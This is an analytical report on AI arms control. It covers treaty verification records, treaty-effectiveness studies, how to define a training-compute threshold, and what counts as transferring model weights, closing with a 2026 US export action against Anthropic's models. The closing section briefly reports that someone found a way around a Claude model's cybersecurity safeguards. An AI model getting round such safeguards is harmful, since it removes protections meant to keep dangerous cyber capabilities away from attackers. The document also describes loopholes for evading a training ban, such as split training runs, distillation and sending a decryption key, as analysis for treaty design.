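Of the three agreements, this one is the most similar to an AI treaty in its parties and subject. It suggests that China will change its conduct for a time, even without inspectors, when it faces a credible economic penalty. But hacking left evidence on the victims' own computers, and security companies earned money by finding it. A secret training run would leave no comparable evidence in the rival country.

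### How common are agreements without oversight?

Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre keeps a database of arms-control agreements. In April 2026 it invited about 60 specialists and students to study the data for two days and draw lessons for AI. One team's paper, *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Tefera, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), sorted 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 by level of oversight. Some gave an independent body access to check compliance, some required states to report on themselves, and some only let states raise concerns with one another. The largest group, nearly 40 per cent, had no oversight.

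The team also found that states made 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s, none in the 2000s, and two in the 2010s. One of those two was New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons and expired in February 2026 without a successor.

These figures show that an AI treaty without inspectors would not be unusual. They do not show how well such treaties work, because the team counted provisions, not violations. The team also gave each agreement the same weight, whether it covers a border region or the world's largest nuclear arsenals. It seems to use "independent" loosely, too. It lists the missile talks of the 1970s among the achievements of the inspection era, although the resulting treaties had no inspectors.

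Tefera and colleagues argue that treaties without enforcement "offer nothing to slow the collapse" when trust deteriorates. Their own examples suggest that inspections do not reliably prevent collapse either. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles (INF) had intrusive inspections until 2001 and still collapsed in 2019, after the United States accused Russia of building a forbidden missile. New START also failed despite having inspections.

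In *Trust but Quantify*, Miars, Riley and colleagues (2026) gave each of 31 agreements a score from 0 to 100 based on six features, including the number of verification mechanisms, how much inspectors may see and whether a party can refuse an inspection. The scores for eight of the agreements are below.

| Agreement | Main means of checking | Score |
|---|---|---|
| START I (1991) | On-site inspections by the parties | 58.69 |
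| New START (2010) | On-site inspections by the parties | 56.84 |
| INF (1987) | On-site inspections by the parties | 53.74 |
| Iran nuclear deal (2015) | Inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency | 48.82 |
| Open Skies (1992) | Observation flights over other parties' territory | 36.47 |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Consultations and complaints, no inspectors | 18.82 |
| Antarctic Treaty (1959) | Visits by the parties' own observers | 17.35 |
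| Seabed Treaty (1971) | Observation, with any inspection by agreement | 13.82 |

On average, treaties on high-risk weapons scored 13.97 points higher for verification than those on low-risk weapons. Miars and colleagues conclude that danger explains only part of the difference. The highest scores mostly went to treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union or Russia, where each side had the power and the motive to demand inspections of the other. Treaties with many members had weaker verification even when the weapons were equally dangerous.

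The two decimal places suggest more precision than the method can support. The team chose its own weights, counting the number of mechanisms and the depth of access most heavily, and its online tool lets users change them. At least one ranking looks wrong, since the Antarctic Treaty gives observers free access but scores slightly lower than the Biological Weapons Convention. The wide gap between START I and the Biological Weapons Convention is believable, but a 14-point difference between averages, from 31 agreements and a two-day project, is a weak basis for any rule about how strictly states will verify limits on AI.

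### Which treaties achieve their aims?

*International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022), a much larger project, reviewed the results of 224 quantitative studies of treaties with more than two parties. A meta-analysis of the 82 better studies found that trade and finance treaties consistently had their intended effects. Treaties on security, human rights, the environment, humanitarian crises and maritime matters had, on average, no measurable intended effects.

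The team then asked whether the design of the less successful treaties made a difference. Enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion from a treaty body, was the only feature that seemed to improve results. In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, their summary for policymakers, Poirier and Hoffman report no such association for oversight, complaint procedures or transparency. They advise governments to be wary of new treaties outside trade and finance, and doubt that those without enforcement are worth the effort.

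Read literally, this counts against the sample treaty and almost as much against one with inspectors. But the oversight in the study was often quite unlike arms inspection. Human-rights treaties, for instance, usually rely on a committee that reads governments' own reports. The study also excluded treaties between two states, including START I, INF and the other agreements with the strongest inspections. Enforcement also depends on knowing whom to punish, so a sanction for secret training would require evidence, whether from a treaty body or another source.

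Poirier and Hoffman also acknowledge that some treaties may lack rigorous studies, so a missing effect is not always proof of failure. They found that studies measuring a treaty's effect from signature reported larger effects than those measuring from ratification or entry into force. They suggest that negotiation itself may change how governments behave. But a government may also sign a treaty because it has already decided to change. A study comparing American policy before and after the Biological Weapons Convention, for instance, could easily credit the treaty with Nixon's earlier decision to disarm.

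### Why compliance can mislead

States that join a treaty already differ from those that stay out before the treaty has any effect. This selection problem also underlies Downs and colleagues' doubts about high compliance.

Researchers have tried hardest to solve this problem for the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu counted 13 earlier statistical studies of the treaty's effect. Six linked membership to less proliferation, and seven had mixed results or found no significant relationship. In *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), they estimated how likely each country was to ratify the treaty in a given year from its known characteristics, then matched members with non-members that had looked about equally likely to join. In the matched sample, the estimated annual probability of pursuing nuclear weapons was 6.65 per cent for non-members and 1.14 per cent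 for members.

The matching works only if the researchers can observe what made countries join. Danny Bressler questions whether they can in *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, the second part of a review for CSIS, a Washington think tank. A government that wants nuclear weapons has good reason to hide it. One state may join because it never wanted the bomb, while another wants it but joins under pressure from allies, and inspections and threats of sanctions then hold it back. In a third, a new leader may regret a predecessor's signature. The data record all three only as members. Bressler still considers the 2016 study the best statistical evidence so far, because a hidden factor would have to be quite large to reverse its result. He adds that the true effect may be impossible to identify, since no one can assign countries to the treaty at random.

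Treaties may still restrain states that were already willing to comply when they joined. Jana von Stein had argued that an apparent effect of international monetary commitments came largely from which states chose to make them. *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (Simmons and Hopkins, 2005) disputed von Stein's statistical method and argued that selection explained little of the gap between her results and Simmons's earlier ones. It also pointed out that a treaty can both attract willing states and restrain them later. This seems right in principle, because a government can sign sincerely and be glad of the promise when a later defence minister wants to break it.

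Even if Fuhrmann and Lupu's estimate is correct, it is evidence for a treaty with inspectors. Bressler argues in the first part of his 2021 review, *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, that inspections help expose secret work and deter governments from starting it. Inspections have had serious failures, especially in Iraq before 1991, but the need to expel inspectors can also make a change of policy visible. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003, three years before its first nuclear test. A new leader who regretted the sample treaty would have no inspectors to expel and no withdrawal clause to invoke, and could start training in secret.

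Verification is not random either, which creates a second selection problem. States may insist on inspectors when they expect cheating, which would make verified treaties look worse than they are. They may also accept inspectors only once they have lost interest in the weapon, which would make verified treaties look better than they are. INF had inspections and collapsed, while ENMOD has none and survives. This difference is better explained by Russia wanting new missiles and nobody being able to control the weather than by inspections destroying treaties.

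### Reading the evidence for AI

Tefera and colleagues suggest that governments worried about autonomous weapons should not wait for the major powers. Their model is the convention on cluster munitions, which supporters negotiated under a two-year deadline and without giving any state a veto. By their count, 111 states signed it, but the United States, Russia and China did not. They argue that it has still made using the weapons more damaging to a user's reputation. That stigma might work for a weapon that leaves unexploded bomblets in a field, but a ban on training above 10^26 FLOP would gain little from a hundred signatories that had no plans to train such a model, unless they controlled something that American and Chinese companies needed, such as chip-making equipment.

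Miars and colleagues instead expect limits on frontier AI to rely on reporting and on checks triggered by particular events, because access to models and training data would be much harder to obtain. They may be right about what governments would accept. But their scores measure treaty design, so the scores don't show whether these lighter measures would prevent cheating.

Comparative studies cannot give a compliance rate for the sample treaty because there are too few similar cases. The most relevant are the Soviet biological weapons programme and Japan's violations of the Washington naval treaty. Both began in secret, and both involved a major power making something it badly wanted despite a treaty ban that had no inspectors. These cases are closer to a training ban than ENMOD or most of the 128 agreements in the Uppsala database.

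The record also includes only the violations that somebody discovered. A researcher assessing compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention in 1978 would have had no proof of Soviet cheating and might have counted the Soviet Union as compliant. The same error could affect any treaty without inspectors, and it always makes compliance look better than it was.

If the United States and China signed a training ban, their conduct around the signing would be better evidence of restraint than years of apparent compliance afterwards. A government would give stronger evidence of restraint by cancelling a large training run its companies had already planned and paid for than by promising not to start one that nobody had proposed.

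## Can a treaty separate forbidden AI work from permitted AI work?

A government can cancel a forbidden training run only if it knows which runs are forbidden. According to *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), arms control is more likely to succeed when the line between acceptable and unacceptable conduct is clear, and such lines are hard to draw for AI. The sample treaty draws this line at 10^26 FLOP. Its drafters could instead have banned training for certain purposes, or training that produces a model with certain abilities.

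### Banning a purpose

Like the Biological Weapons Convention, the Chemical Weapons Convention uses a general-purpose criterion. It treats a toxic chemical as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and the type and quantity fit that purpose. The convention therefore allows chlorine for water treatment but bans it in artillery shells.

A rule of this kind doesn't go out of date. Bijl and colleagues point out that the wording of the 1972 biological convention covers gene drives and pathogens designed with AI, even though its drafters knew nothing of gene editing. But a violation depends on intent, which Bijl and colleagues consider practically impossible to prove.

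In biology, the quantity of a material can reveal its purpose, as when Iraq imported far more growth medium than its hospitals could use. If Article 1 of the sample treaty banned AI training "on a scale that has no peaceful justification", almost any training run would still be allowed, because a company can sell access to the resulting model, and no amount of computing is obviously more than commercial use could justify.

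*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) goes too far in concluding that civilian and military AI research are "completely inseparable". If an air force trains a model further on radar recordings of enemy aircraft, the purpose is clear from the data. But the large general training run that comes first, which is what Article 1 covers, could serve civilian or military purposes. A rule based on purpose would work better for some limits on deployment, such as a ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons.

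### Banning a quantity

A compute threshold avoids the question of intent, and numerical limits are common in arms control. The 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty, for example, limited American and Soviet underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but there were still disputes about compliance. In the 1980s the Reagan administration said the Soviet Union had probably exceeded the limit, while many seismologists thought the American method overestimated the size of Soviet explosions because it did not allow properly for the rock at the test site.

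For AI, the parties would also have to agree on what computation to count and how, which the sample treaty doesn't specify. A company might train a model with 8 × 10^25 FLOP and then improve it with another 5 × 10^25 FLOP of reinforcement learning, in which the model earns rewards for good answers. The total would exceed the limit, but neither stage would do so alone. They would also have to decide whether to count failed attempts and the computation an older model used to write training data. They would need a rule for numerical precision too, because many chips can do about twice as many 8-bit calculations as more precise 16-bit ones in the same time.

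NIPP (2026), an American think tank, argues that treating AI as a class of weapons that states can count and cap is a category error, because AI is a general-purpose capability and the real competition is over inputs such as chips, factories and talent. This is a good objection to a treaty that tries to count "AI weapons", but a weaker one to Article 1, which limits the use of one of those inputs. The more serious problem is that compute is only a proxy for danger, since two models trained with the same amount can have very different abilities.

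### Banning a capability

A capability limit would target the danger directly. Article 1 might ban any model that can design a new pathogen or break into the computers that run a power grid. But nobody can confidently predict what a large model will be able to do before training it. A government could try to follow the treaty and discover only after training that its model was banned. It could then delete the model, but other states would have no way to know whether it had kept a copy.

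*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) contrasts this with the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the similar-looking SS-25. The SS-25 carried one warhead instead of three, so inspectors could tell the two missiles apart by measuring neutrons coming through the canister. Researchers who study the internal workings of AI models have no comparable measurement that experts everywhere would accept.

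The result of a capability test also depends on who runs it. A model may fail at a task on the first attempt and succeed with a search tool, more time or fifty more attempts, so a developer who wants a low score can stop testing early. Under the sample treaty, each party would test its own models. A rival could repeat the test only with access to the model, which its owner would have strong reasons to refuse.

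A numerical limit is therefore the least bad way to define a training ban, because a developer can calculate before a run begins whether it will exceed the limit. Capability tests would be more useful as evidence that the limit needs to change.

### Why some technologies are harder to limit

Almost every military technology has a civilian counterpart, yet states have managed to limit warships but not drones. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) attributes such differences to two properties of the technology.

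They call the first distinguishability, meaning how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use. It depends on what the equipment looks like, whether military and civilian versions require different production methods, where owners put them, and how quickly someone can convert one into the other. When the uses look alike, a state needs better intelligence or more intrusive inspections to detect cheating.

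The other property is integration, meaning how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Cheap technologies with many applications tend to be deeply integrated. The more integrated a technology is, the more inspections reveal beyond what the treaty covers. An inspector at a nuclear plant learns mainly about nuclear work, while one who examines satellites may learn how an entire army navigates and communicates.

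Agreement is hardest when a technology's military and civilian uses look alike and it is deeply integrated into both sectors. States then have the greatest need for inspections, but allowing them is also riskiest. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination the "dead zone".

| | Uses are easy to tell apart | Uses look alike |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow use** | Few obstacles: long-range rockets since 1970, early satellites | Cheating is hard to detect, but states can accept inspectors: nuclear and chemical technology |
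| **Wide use** | Inspections reveal too much, but states can often do without them: warships, aircraft, artillery | Dead zone: cyber weapons, recent drones, satellites since 1970, modern biotechnology |

Missiles and space rockets became easier to tell apart over time. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles. Soviet missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites, so the Americans wanted to inspect both, and the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s the missiles were in underground silos, while the space rockets had grown larger and still stood on open launch pads. American analysts could now distinguish them, and the United States stopped demanding inspections.

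Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989, partly because a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to include the American space shuttle. The Americans insisted it was not a weapon but struggled to prove this. They also feared that inspections would expose other military and commercial secrets.

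Civilian and military nuclear work are just as hard to tell apart, since the same plant can enrich uranium for a reactor or a bomb. But nuclear technology has a narrower range of uses than AI. When West German officials considered inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1967, they worried about Soviet industrial espionage in the nuclear industry, not about exposing the rest of their defences.

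Vaynman and Volpe tested the theory on 29 cases drawn from 24 technologies, some of which they divided into periods. By their own coding, 23 cases strongly support the theory, one supports it moderately, five are neutral and none contradicts it. This result is somewhat suspect because the same two researchers judged both the technologies and the outcomes. They also gave chemical technology and modern biotechnology identical scores: uses look alike, military integration is low and civilian integration is high. Yet only biotechnology is in the dead zone, and the chemical convention has inspectors while the biological one does not. Some other factor, such as the American rejection of the 2001 biological protocol, must explain the difference.

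The theory also concerns only which agreements states can make, so the naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s count in its favour even though Japan cheated. The dead zone does not prevent states from signing a treaty without inspectors, as the Biological Weapons Convention shows. It mainly suggests that the parties to the sample treaty would struggle to add inspectors later.

### Where AI fits

AI deployment belongs in the dead zone because an army can summarise intelligence reports with the same model that an office uses to summarise meetings, and both military and civilian users are finding more uses for such models. For this reason, Vaynman and Volpe expect controls on military AI to face insurmountable problems. They suggest limiting what states do with AI instead of what they possess, but admit that other states could then respond only after the damage was done. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025)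 applies the theory to AI in general and also finds that arms control is unlikely to succeed.

AI training is a more hopeful case. Military and civilian runs look alike, but Article 1 bans both above the threshold, so other states only have to distinguish a very large run from a data centre's other work. AI training is a mixed case on integration. Few companies train frontier models, but those models spread through the whole economy, and an inspector could learn a great deal by watching one being trained. Daley (2026) notes in *Proving the Negative* that a monitor might discover how fast a country can mobilise its computing power and which facilities do national-security work. He places large training clusters "uneasily between" missile silos and biotechnology.

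AI chips are easy to recognise, but their purpose is hard to identify because the same chip can serve a hospital or an air force. They are already widely used, and their use is growing, but their manufacture is unusually concentrated. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) compares AI training to uranium enrichment and finds the chip supply chain easier to monitor. Between 6 and 59 manufacturers make each of the dual-use goods covered by the main nuclear export-control group, whereas a single company controls many of the steps in making advanced chips. Chips therefore resemble nuclear technology while they are being made and sold, but are closer to the dead zone once they are in use. Vaynman and Volpe's data can't settle the matter because the data exclude components such as microprocessors.

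### The limits in a detailed draft

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) combine all three kinds of line. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which argues that superintelligent AI built with anything like current methods would probably kill everyone. Their draft bans the pursuit of superintelligence, defined as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test whether an AI has that ability, so the draft relies on compute thresholds. It presumes that any unauthorised work above its limits is aimed at superintelligence, which removes the need to prove intent.

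The draft leaves training runs below 10^22 FLOP free of oversight. Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer must report the run in advance and use only techniques on an approved list, and American and Chinese inspectors must both approve the run in writing. Under the commentary on this article, however, such runs need reporting but not approval, which contradicts the article. Above 10^24 FLOP, training is illegal unless the treaty's technical body grants an exception, such as one for self-driving cars.

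The main limit is a hundredth of the sample treaty's and less than the 3 × 10^24 FLOP used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model. A separate limit of 10^23 FLOP applies to further training of finished models. Scher and colleagues included it because between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and anyone could download many of them. The draft also settles some of the counting problems in Article 1 by defining training as any process that optimises a model's parameters and by counting either total operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher.

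The draft also restricts research, including work on better training methods for general-purpose AI, training spread over many sites, alternatives to machine learning, and better chips. A research division would classify this work as monitored or banned, and parties could not fund, teach or publish banned work.

The restriction on training methods sets a much less clear boundary than a number would. The paper's version covers methods that would "significantly" raise capabilities toward superintelligence or "dramatically" reduce the computation needed. The version on the website If Anyone Builds It covers any improvement to frontier methods that raises capability or efficiency. A technique that cut training costs by 5 per cent would probably fall under the second wording but not the first.

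For this reason the draft lets the research division, which has a representative from each party, interpret the boundary and propose changes. The head of the technical body can change a compute threshold or a research boundary immediately if waiting would be dangerous. But the change lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it, and the United States and China, the council's first members, each have a veto. If Chinese engineers found a much more efficient training method, China could block a lower threshold, and the old threshold would remain in force.

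### How fast a fixed threshold erodes

An old number becomes less useful every year because developers learn to do more with the same computation. If efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, a run of C FLOP after t years achieves what would originally have taken

C × g^t.

If efficiency improves threefold each year, a 10^24 FLOP run can do after two years what previously took 9 × 10^24 FLOP. If it improves sixfold each year, the same run can do what took 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. The sample treaty allows a run just below 10^26 FLOP, which after two years would match a run of about 9 × 10^26 FLOP today at the slower rate, or 3.6 × 10^27 FLOP at the faster one.

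Estimates of g vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives roughly two to six, citing a 2024 study. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) compares several measures. By one, based on language models from 2012 to 2023, the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, an efficiency gain of about 2.7-fold a year. Another, based on the falling price of running open-weight models, gives 3.2-fold, with a 90 per cent interval from 1.5 to 6.8. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives a central estimate of sixfold. For frontier models alone, its estimate is ninefold, with a range of 3 to 40.

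| Yearly improvement | Basis | What a 10^24 FLOP run matches after two years | Time until it matches a 10^26 FLOP run today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | Low end of the price-based estimate | 2.4 × 10^24 | 11 years |
| 2.7-fold | Halving every 8.4 months | 7.2 × 10^24 | 4.7 years |
| 3-fold | Rate used by Scher and colleagues | 9 × 10^24 | 4.2 years |
| 6-fold | *A Rosetta Stone*, central estimate | 3.6 × 10^25 | 2.6 years |
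| 9-fold | *A Rosetta Stone*, frontier models | 8.1 × 10^25 | 2.1 years |
| 40-fold | *A Rosetta Stone*, top of the frontier range | 1.6 × 10^27 | 1.2 years |

A steady yearly rate of algorithmic progress may be misleading. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that gains were far larger for big training runs than for small ones. At 2023 levels of compute, 72 per cent of the measured improvement, on a logarithmic scale, came from one change, replacing an older design with the transformer, which today's language models use. A treaty that stopped runs from growing might therefore slow this kind of progress below its historical rate. But the next large gain could arrive all at once, with little warning that the threshold had become too high.

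The parties could lower the limit on a schedule, for example by dividing it by three each year. If the true rate of improvement was sixfold a year, developers could still match a run four times the original limit after two years. If it was only 1.5-fold, they could match a run of only about a quarter of the original limit, and would complain that the treaty was taking away abilities they had been promised. A falling limit would also apply to smaller facilities, where runs would be harder for other states to notice. A run that takes 29,000 chips today would need about 3,200 in two years at threefold improvement a year, and about 800 at sixfold.

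### Computation at the time of use

A training limit does not cover another source of progress, the computation a finished model uses to answer each question. Developers can improve its answers by increasing that computation, for instance by letting the model work through a problem at length or make many attempts and choose the best. As Daley points out, this can add capabilities without a new training run.

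Article 1 does not count the computation used to run a model. A data centre that could complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in a hundred days could instead use that much computation every hundred days to run a legal model on weapons research.

Extending the threshold to deployment would not solve the problem. Millions of harmless conversations may use as much computation as one dangerous project, so a limit low enough to stop the project would also shut down an ordinary service. Other states would need to know what the chips were working on, which brings back the question of purpose. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that controls on use would be more invasive, and they concentrate on stopping dangerous models from being trained. That is reasonable for future models but does little about existing ones.

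### Doubtful cases with nobody to decide them

If the company described earlier, which used 8 × 10^25 FLOP for initial training and 5 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, were Chinese, American lawyers would add the two figures together. They would argue that Article 1 limits the computation used to train "an AI model" and that there is only one model. Chinese lawyers could reply that these were two training runs, each within the limit. The American reading seems better under Article 31 of the Vienna Convention, which starts from the ordinary meaning of a treaty's words in their context and in light of its purpose. But the sample treaty gives no body the power to rule on which reading is right, so each government would act on its own.

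If the United States suspended the treaty and trained a larger model, China could call that the first real breach. In the payoff model, an unclear line between forbidden and permitted work has the same effect as a false alarm, because a state that never meant to cheat can still lose its rival's restraint. An unclear line also favors less cautious governments, which would use every reading of the treaty that let them train more, while a cautious government would stay well below 10^26 FLOP to avoid an accusation.

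Better measurements would not remove these disagreements. Daley recalls that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a complete nuclear test ban, while the United States wanted seven. The numbers reflected how much doubt each government would accept, not seismological findings. The treaty signed that year left out underground tests. Daley expects similar arguments about how to add up the compute in a training run spread across several sites, and about when better methods have made a compute threshold obsolete. He warns that opponents of an agreement could present every such unresolved question as proof that the agreement cannot be verified.

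Drafters can settle some cases in advance, as the ENMOD negotiators did when they recorded what "widespread" and "long-lasting" meant. The sample treaty could count all computation that has ever changed a model's weights, plus any used to generate its training data. That rule would decide the Chinese company's case, but not a case about a technique invented two years later, when each government would already know which answer favoured its own companies.

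## What counts as transferring an AI model?

Article 2 of the sample treaty forbids parties from transferring a model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, or control over it, to anyone. Weapons treaties have used the word "transfer" for decades with fairly few disputes, mainly because a shell or a missile, unlike a model, can be in only one place at a time.

### What weapons treaties assume

Article III of the Biological Weapons Convention forbids parties to transfer the banned items "to any recipient whatsoever, directly or indirectly". Article I of the Chemical Weapons Convention forbids them to transfer chemical weapons to anyone, directly or indirectly. Neither convention defines "transfer", but this wording covers transfers to companies and terrorist groups as well as states, and sales through a middleman. Both conventions also forbid parties to help others get the weapons.

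The 1997 convention banning anti-personnel mines defines a transfer as involving the movement of mines into or out of a country and also the handover of title to them and control over them. Parties disagreed about whether both had to happen. Some thought that the United States, which has never joined, could take its own mines across their territory because it kept ownership. The Arms Trade Treaty of 2013 is clearer, since it does not apply when a state moves its own weapons abroad for its own use and continues to own them.

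These clauses suit physical objects. A party to the Chemical Weapons Convention may hold at most one tonne of the most dangerous listed chemicals, for purposes such as medical research. If it sends a kilogram to another party, it has a kilogram less. Both governments report the shipment, so the treaty's inspectors can compare the two reports. The recipient can also destroy what it received.

Model weights are transferred by copying, so the giver keeps a perfect copy and loses only exclusive possession. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection can copy in about 13 minutes. The recipient can make further copies just as easily. A government that regretted a transfer could ask for the file back, but that would not restore its exclusive possession, because the recipient could keep a copy. International law normally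 requires a state that breaks a treaty to restore the earlier situation if it can, but a state that broke a treaty by transferring model weights could not do so.

Biological agents are more like software, because a laboratory can share a culture and regrow its own. In the 1980s an American microbe collection sent anthrax strains to Iraq under licences from the US Commerce Department, and still had the strains afterwards. But Iraq needed a factory to turn a culture into a weapon, whereas the recipient of a model's weights needs only enough chips to run the model, and may already own them.

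### Eight ways to share a model

Article 1 makes each government responsible for its companies, but Article 2 mentions only the parties themselves, which leaves a gap however "transfer" is defined. Under the general law of state responsibility, a private company's act counts as its government's only if the government directs or adopts it. If an American company published a forbidden model, the US government could therefore say that it had transferred nothing. The rest of this section assumes that the parties have closed this gap by requiring each government to enforce the ban at home, as the Biological Weapons Convention does.

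On a narrow reading, a transfer happens when somebody else gets a working copy of the model's weights. A broad reading also includes cases where they gain the model's abilities, or much of what is needed to reproduce them, without getting the weights.

| Act | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| Sending the weights to an ally | Transfer | Transfer |
| Publishing the weights | Transfer | Transfer |
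| Storing an encrypted copy abroad | No transfer while only the owner has the key | The same |
| Running the model on foreign servers | Transfer only if the host can copy the weights | Transfer if the host can copy the weights or use the model |
| Selling API access | No transfer | Transfer |
| Letting a buyer train another model on the outputs | No transfer | Transfer |
| Publishing the training method | No transfer | Arguable |
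| Employing a foreign engineer at home | Transfer only if the engineer gets a copy | Transfer if the engineer learns how to rebuild the model |

Sending the weights to an ally is the simplest case. "Anyone" includes allies and other parties to the treaty. Article 2 bans transferring the model as well as transferring control, so the ban would apply even if a government said it had kept control, as the United States says of the nuclear bombs it stations in Europe.

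Publishing a model's weights, which makes it an open-weight model, probably counts as a transfer under a clause that says "anyone", because each person who downloads the file gets a complete copy. A lawyer could argue that a transfer needs a particular recipient and that a publisher has none, but this is a weak argument against that wording. Publication also goes further than a gift to an ally, because the file reaches states outside the treaty, the publisher can't cut off a user, and users can train away the model's refusals.

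An encrypted copy of a model on a foreign disk has crossed a border, which would matter if "transfer" meant physical movement. But without the key, the host has only a terabyte of unreadable data. Both readings sensibly allow this storage, but it gives a party a way to cheat. The party could lawfully store the file in a friendly country, perhaps with other governments' knowledge, and complete the transfer later by sending the key. A typical 256-bit key can be written in 64 characters, so the other governments would not notice the message.

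To run the model abroad, the owner normally has to decrypt the weights in the memory of the host's machines. Some chips can keep the weights encrypted there, which makes copying harder as long as the chips have no exploitable flaw. Whether the host could copy the weights therefore depends on the technical setup of a particular building, which the other parties would have no way to examine.

The two readings differ most over API access. A foreign air force that can put unlimited questions to a model gets most of the benefit of owning it, but the provider can end the service at any time. However, since "anyone" includes domestic customers, the broad reading would also count selling them API access as a transfer. Article 2 would then ban most commercial deployment, which the treaty otherwise does not restrict. That is a good reason to think the parties meant something narrower.

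A customer can collect a model's answers and train another model on them, which engineers call distillation. The new model has different weights but can acquire many of the original's abilities. If its training takes 10^25 FLOP, Article 1 permits it, and Article 2 does not apply to passing it on. The drafters might also count the computation that produced the training data under Article 1, but this would rarely change the result, because generating the answers takes far less computation than training the original model did.

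Publishing a training method tells others how to train the model. The weapons conventions could treat this as assistance if it helped someone build a banned weapon, but the sample treaty has no clause on assistance, and the word "model" hardly covers a paper about how to train one. A foreign engineer working domestically may also learn the method and leave the country with it memorized, without carrying any file that customs officers could find. American law covers that case in unusual detail.

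### How US export rules define the same act

American export controls apply to software and know-how as well as goods, so US officials have long had to decide when information leaves the country. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces most of these rules. Its basic definition, in *§ 734.13 Export*, covers any "actual shipment or transmission out of the United States" and the release of technology or source code to a foreigner inside the country. The law treats such a release, called a "deemed export", as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. The deemed-export rule excludes object code, the form of a program that computers run and people can't easily read. A transfer of control or ownership can also be an export, but only for spacecraft.

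The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.15 Release* says a "release" happens when a foreigner learns technology or source code by inspecting an item, or through speech or writing. A company that shows its training code to a Chinese engineer in California may therefore need a licence, even if the code never leaves the building. It needs no licence to let her use a finished program that reveals no technology or source code. Anyone who causes a release by sharing a password or key needs the same permission as an exporter, so the 64-character message would count as a transfer.

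The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.18 Activities that are not exports, reexports, or transfers* exempts encrypted storage abroad if the material is unclassified, the encryption runs from end to end and meets a set standard, and no third party has the means to decrypt it. The owner also may not deliberately store the material in a country under an American arms embargo. An encrypted model could therefore be stored in Britain without a licence, but not in China.

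US export rules mostly exclude published material. Guidance on encryption from the Bureau of Industry and Security gives free apps posted online as a common example. A company may therefore need a licence to send a program to one foreign customer but not to publish it for everyone. The exemption protects scientific exchange and free speech, and it reflects the fact that nobody can recall a published file. It would be strange for Article 2 to copy this exemption, though, because publication spreads an AI model further than any other kind of transfer.

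The first American control written specifically for model weights kept this exemption. President Joe Biden's administration issued it in January 2025, days before leaving office, as part of the AI Diffusion Rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's summary of the rule describes a control on weights for "certain advanced closed-weight dual-use AI models". The threshold was 10^26 operations, the same as the sample treaty's. In some cases, cloud companies also had to ask whether a customer renting computing power meant to export the finished model, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025).

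The control never had much effect. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) reports that on 13 May 2025 the Trump administration told its officials not to enforce the rule. The rule's main requirements were due to begin two days later. BIS deleted the entry for model weights on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that BIS also removed a companion rule that had extended the control to some weights produced abroad.

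### The letter to Anthropic

By then the government had tried to control two models without using the weights rule. On 12 June 2026 Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, sent the AI company Anthropic a letter about its Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 models. Anthropic now needed a licence for any export or transfer of the models, according to an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown on Mondaq (2026). The requirement covered every foreign person worldwide, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States.

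Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share one underlying model. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that Fable 5 was on general sale with safeguards, while a smaller group had Mythos 5, with some of the safeguards lifted. Officials acted after hearing that someone had found a way around Fable 5's limits on cybersecurity work, such as finding unknown flaws in software. Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026) reports that the information came from an Amazon researcher through the company's chief executive.

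Anthropic said it could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it turned both models off for everyone but kept its older models available. The company called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written evidence for the government's view.

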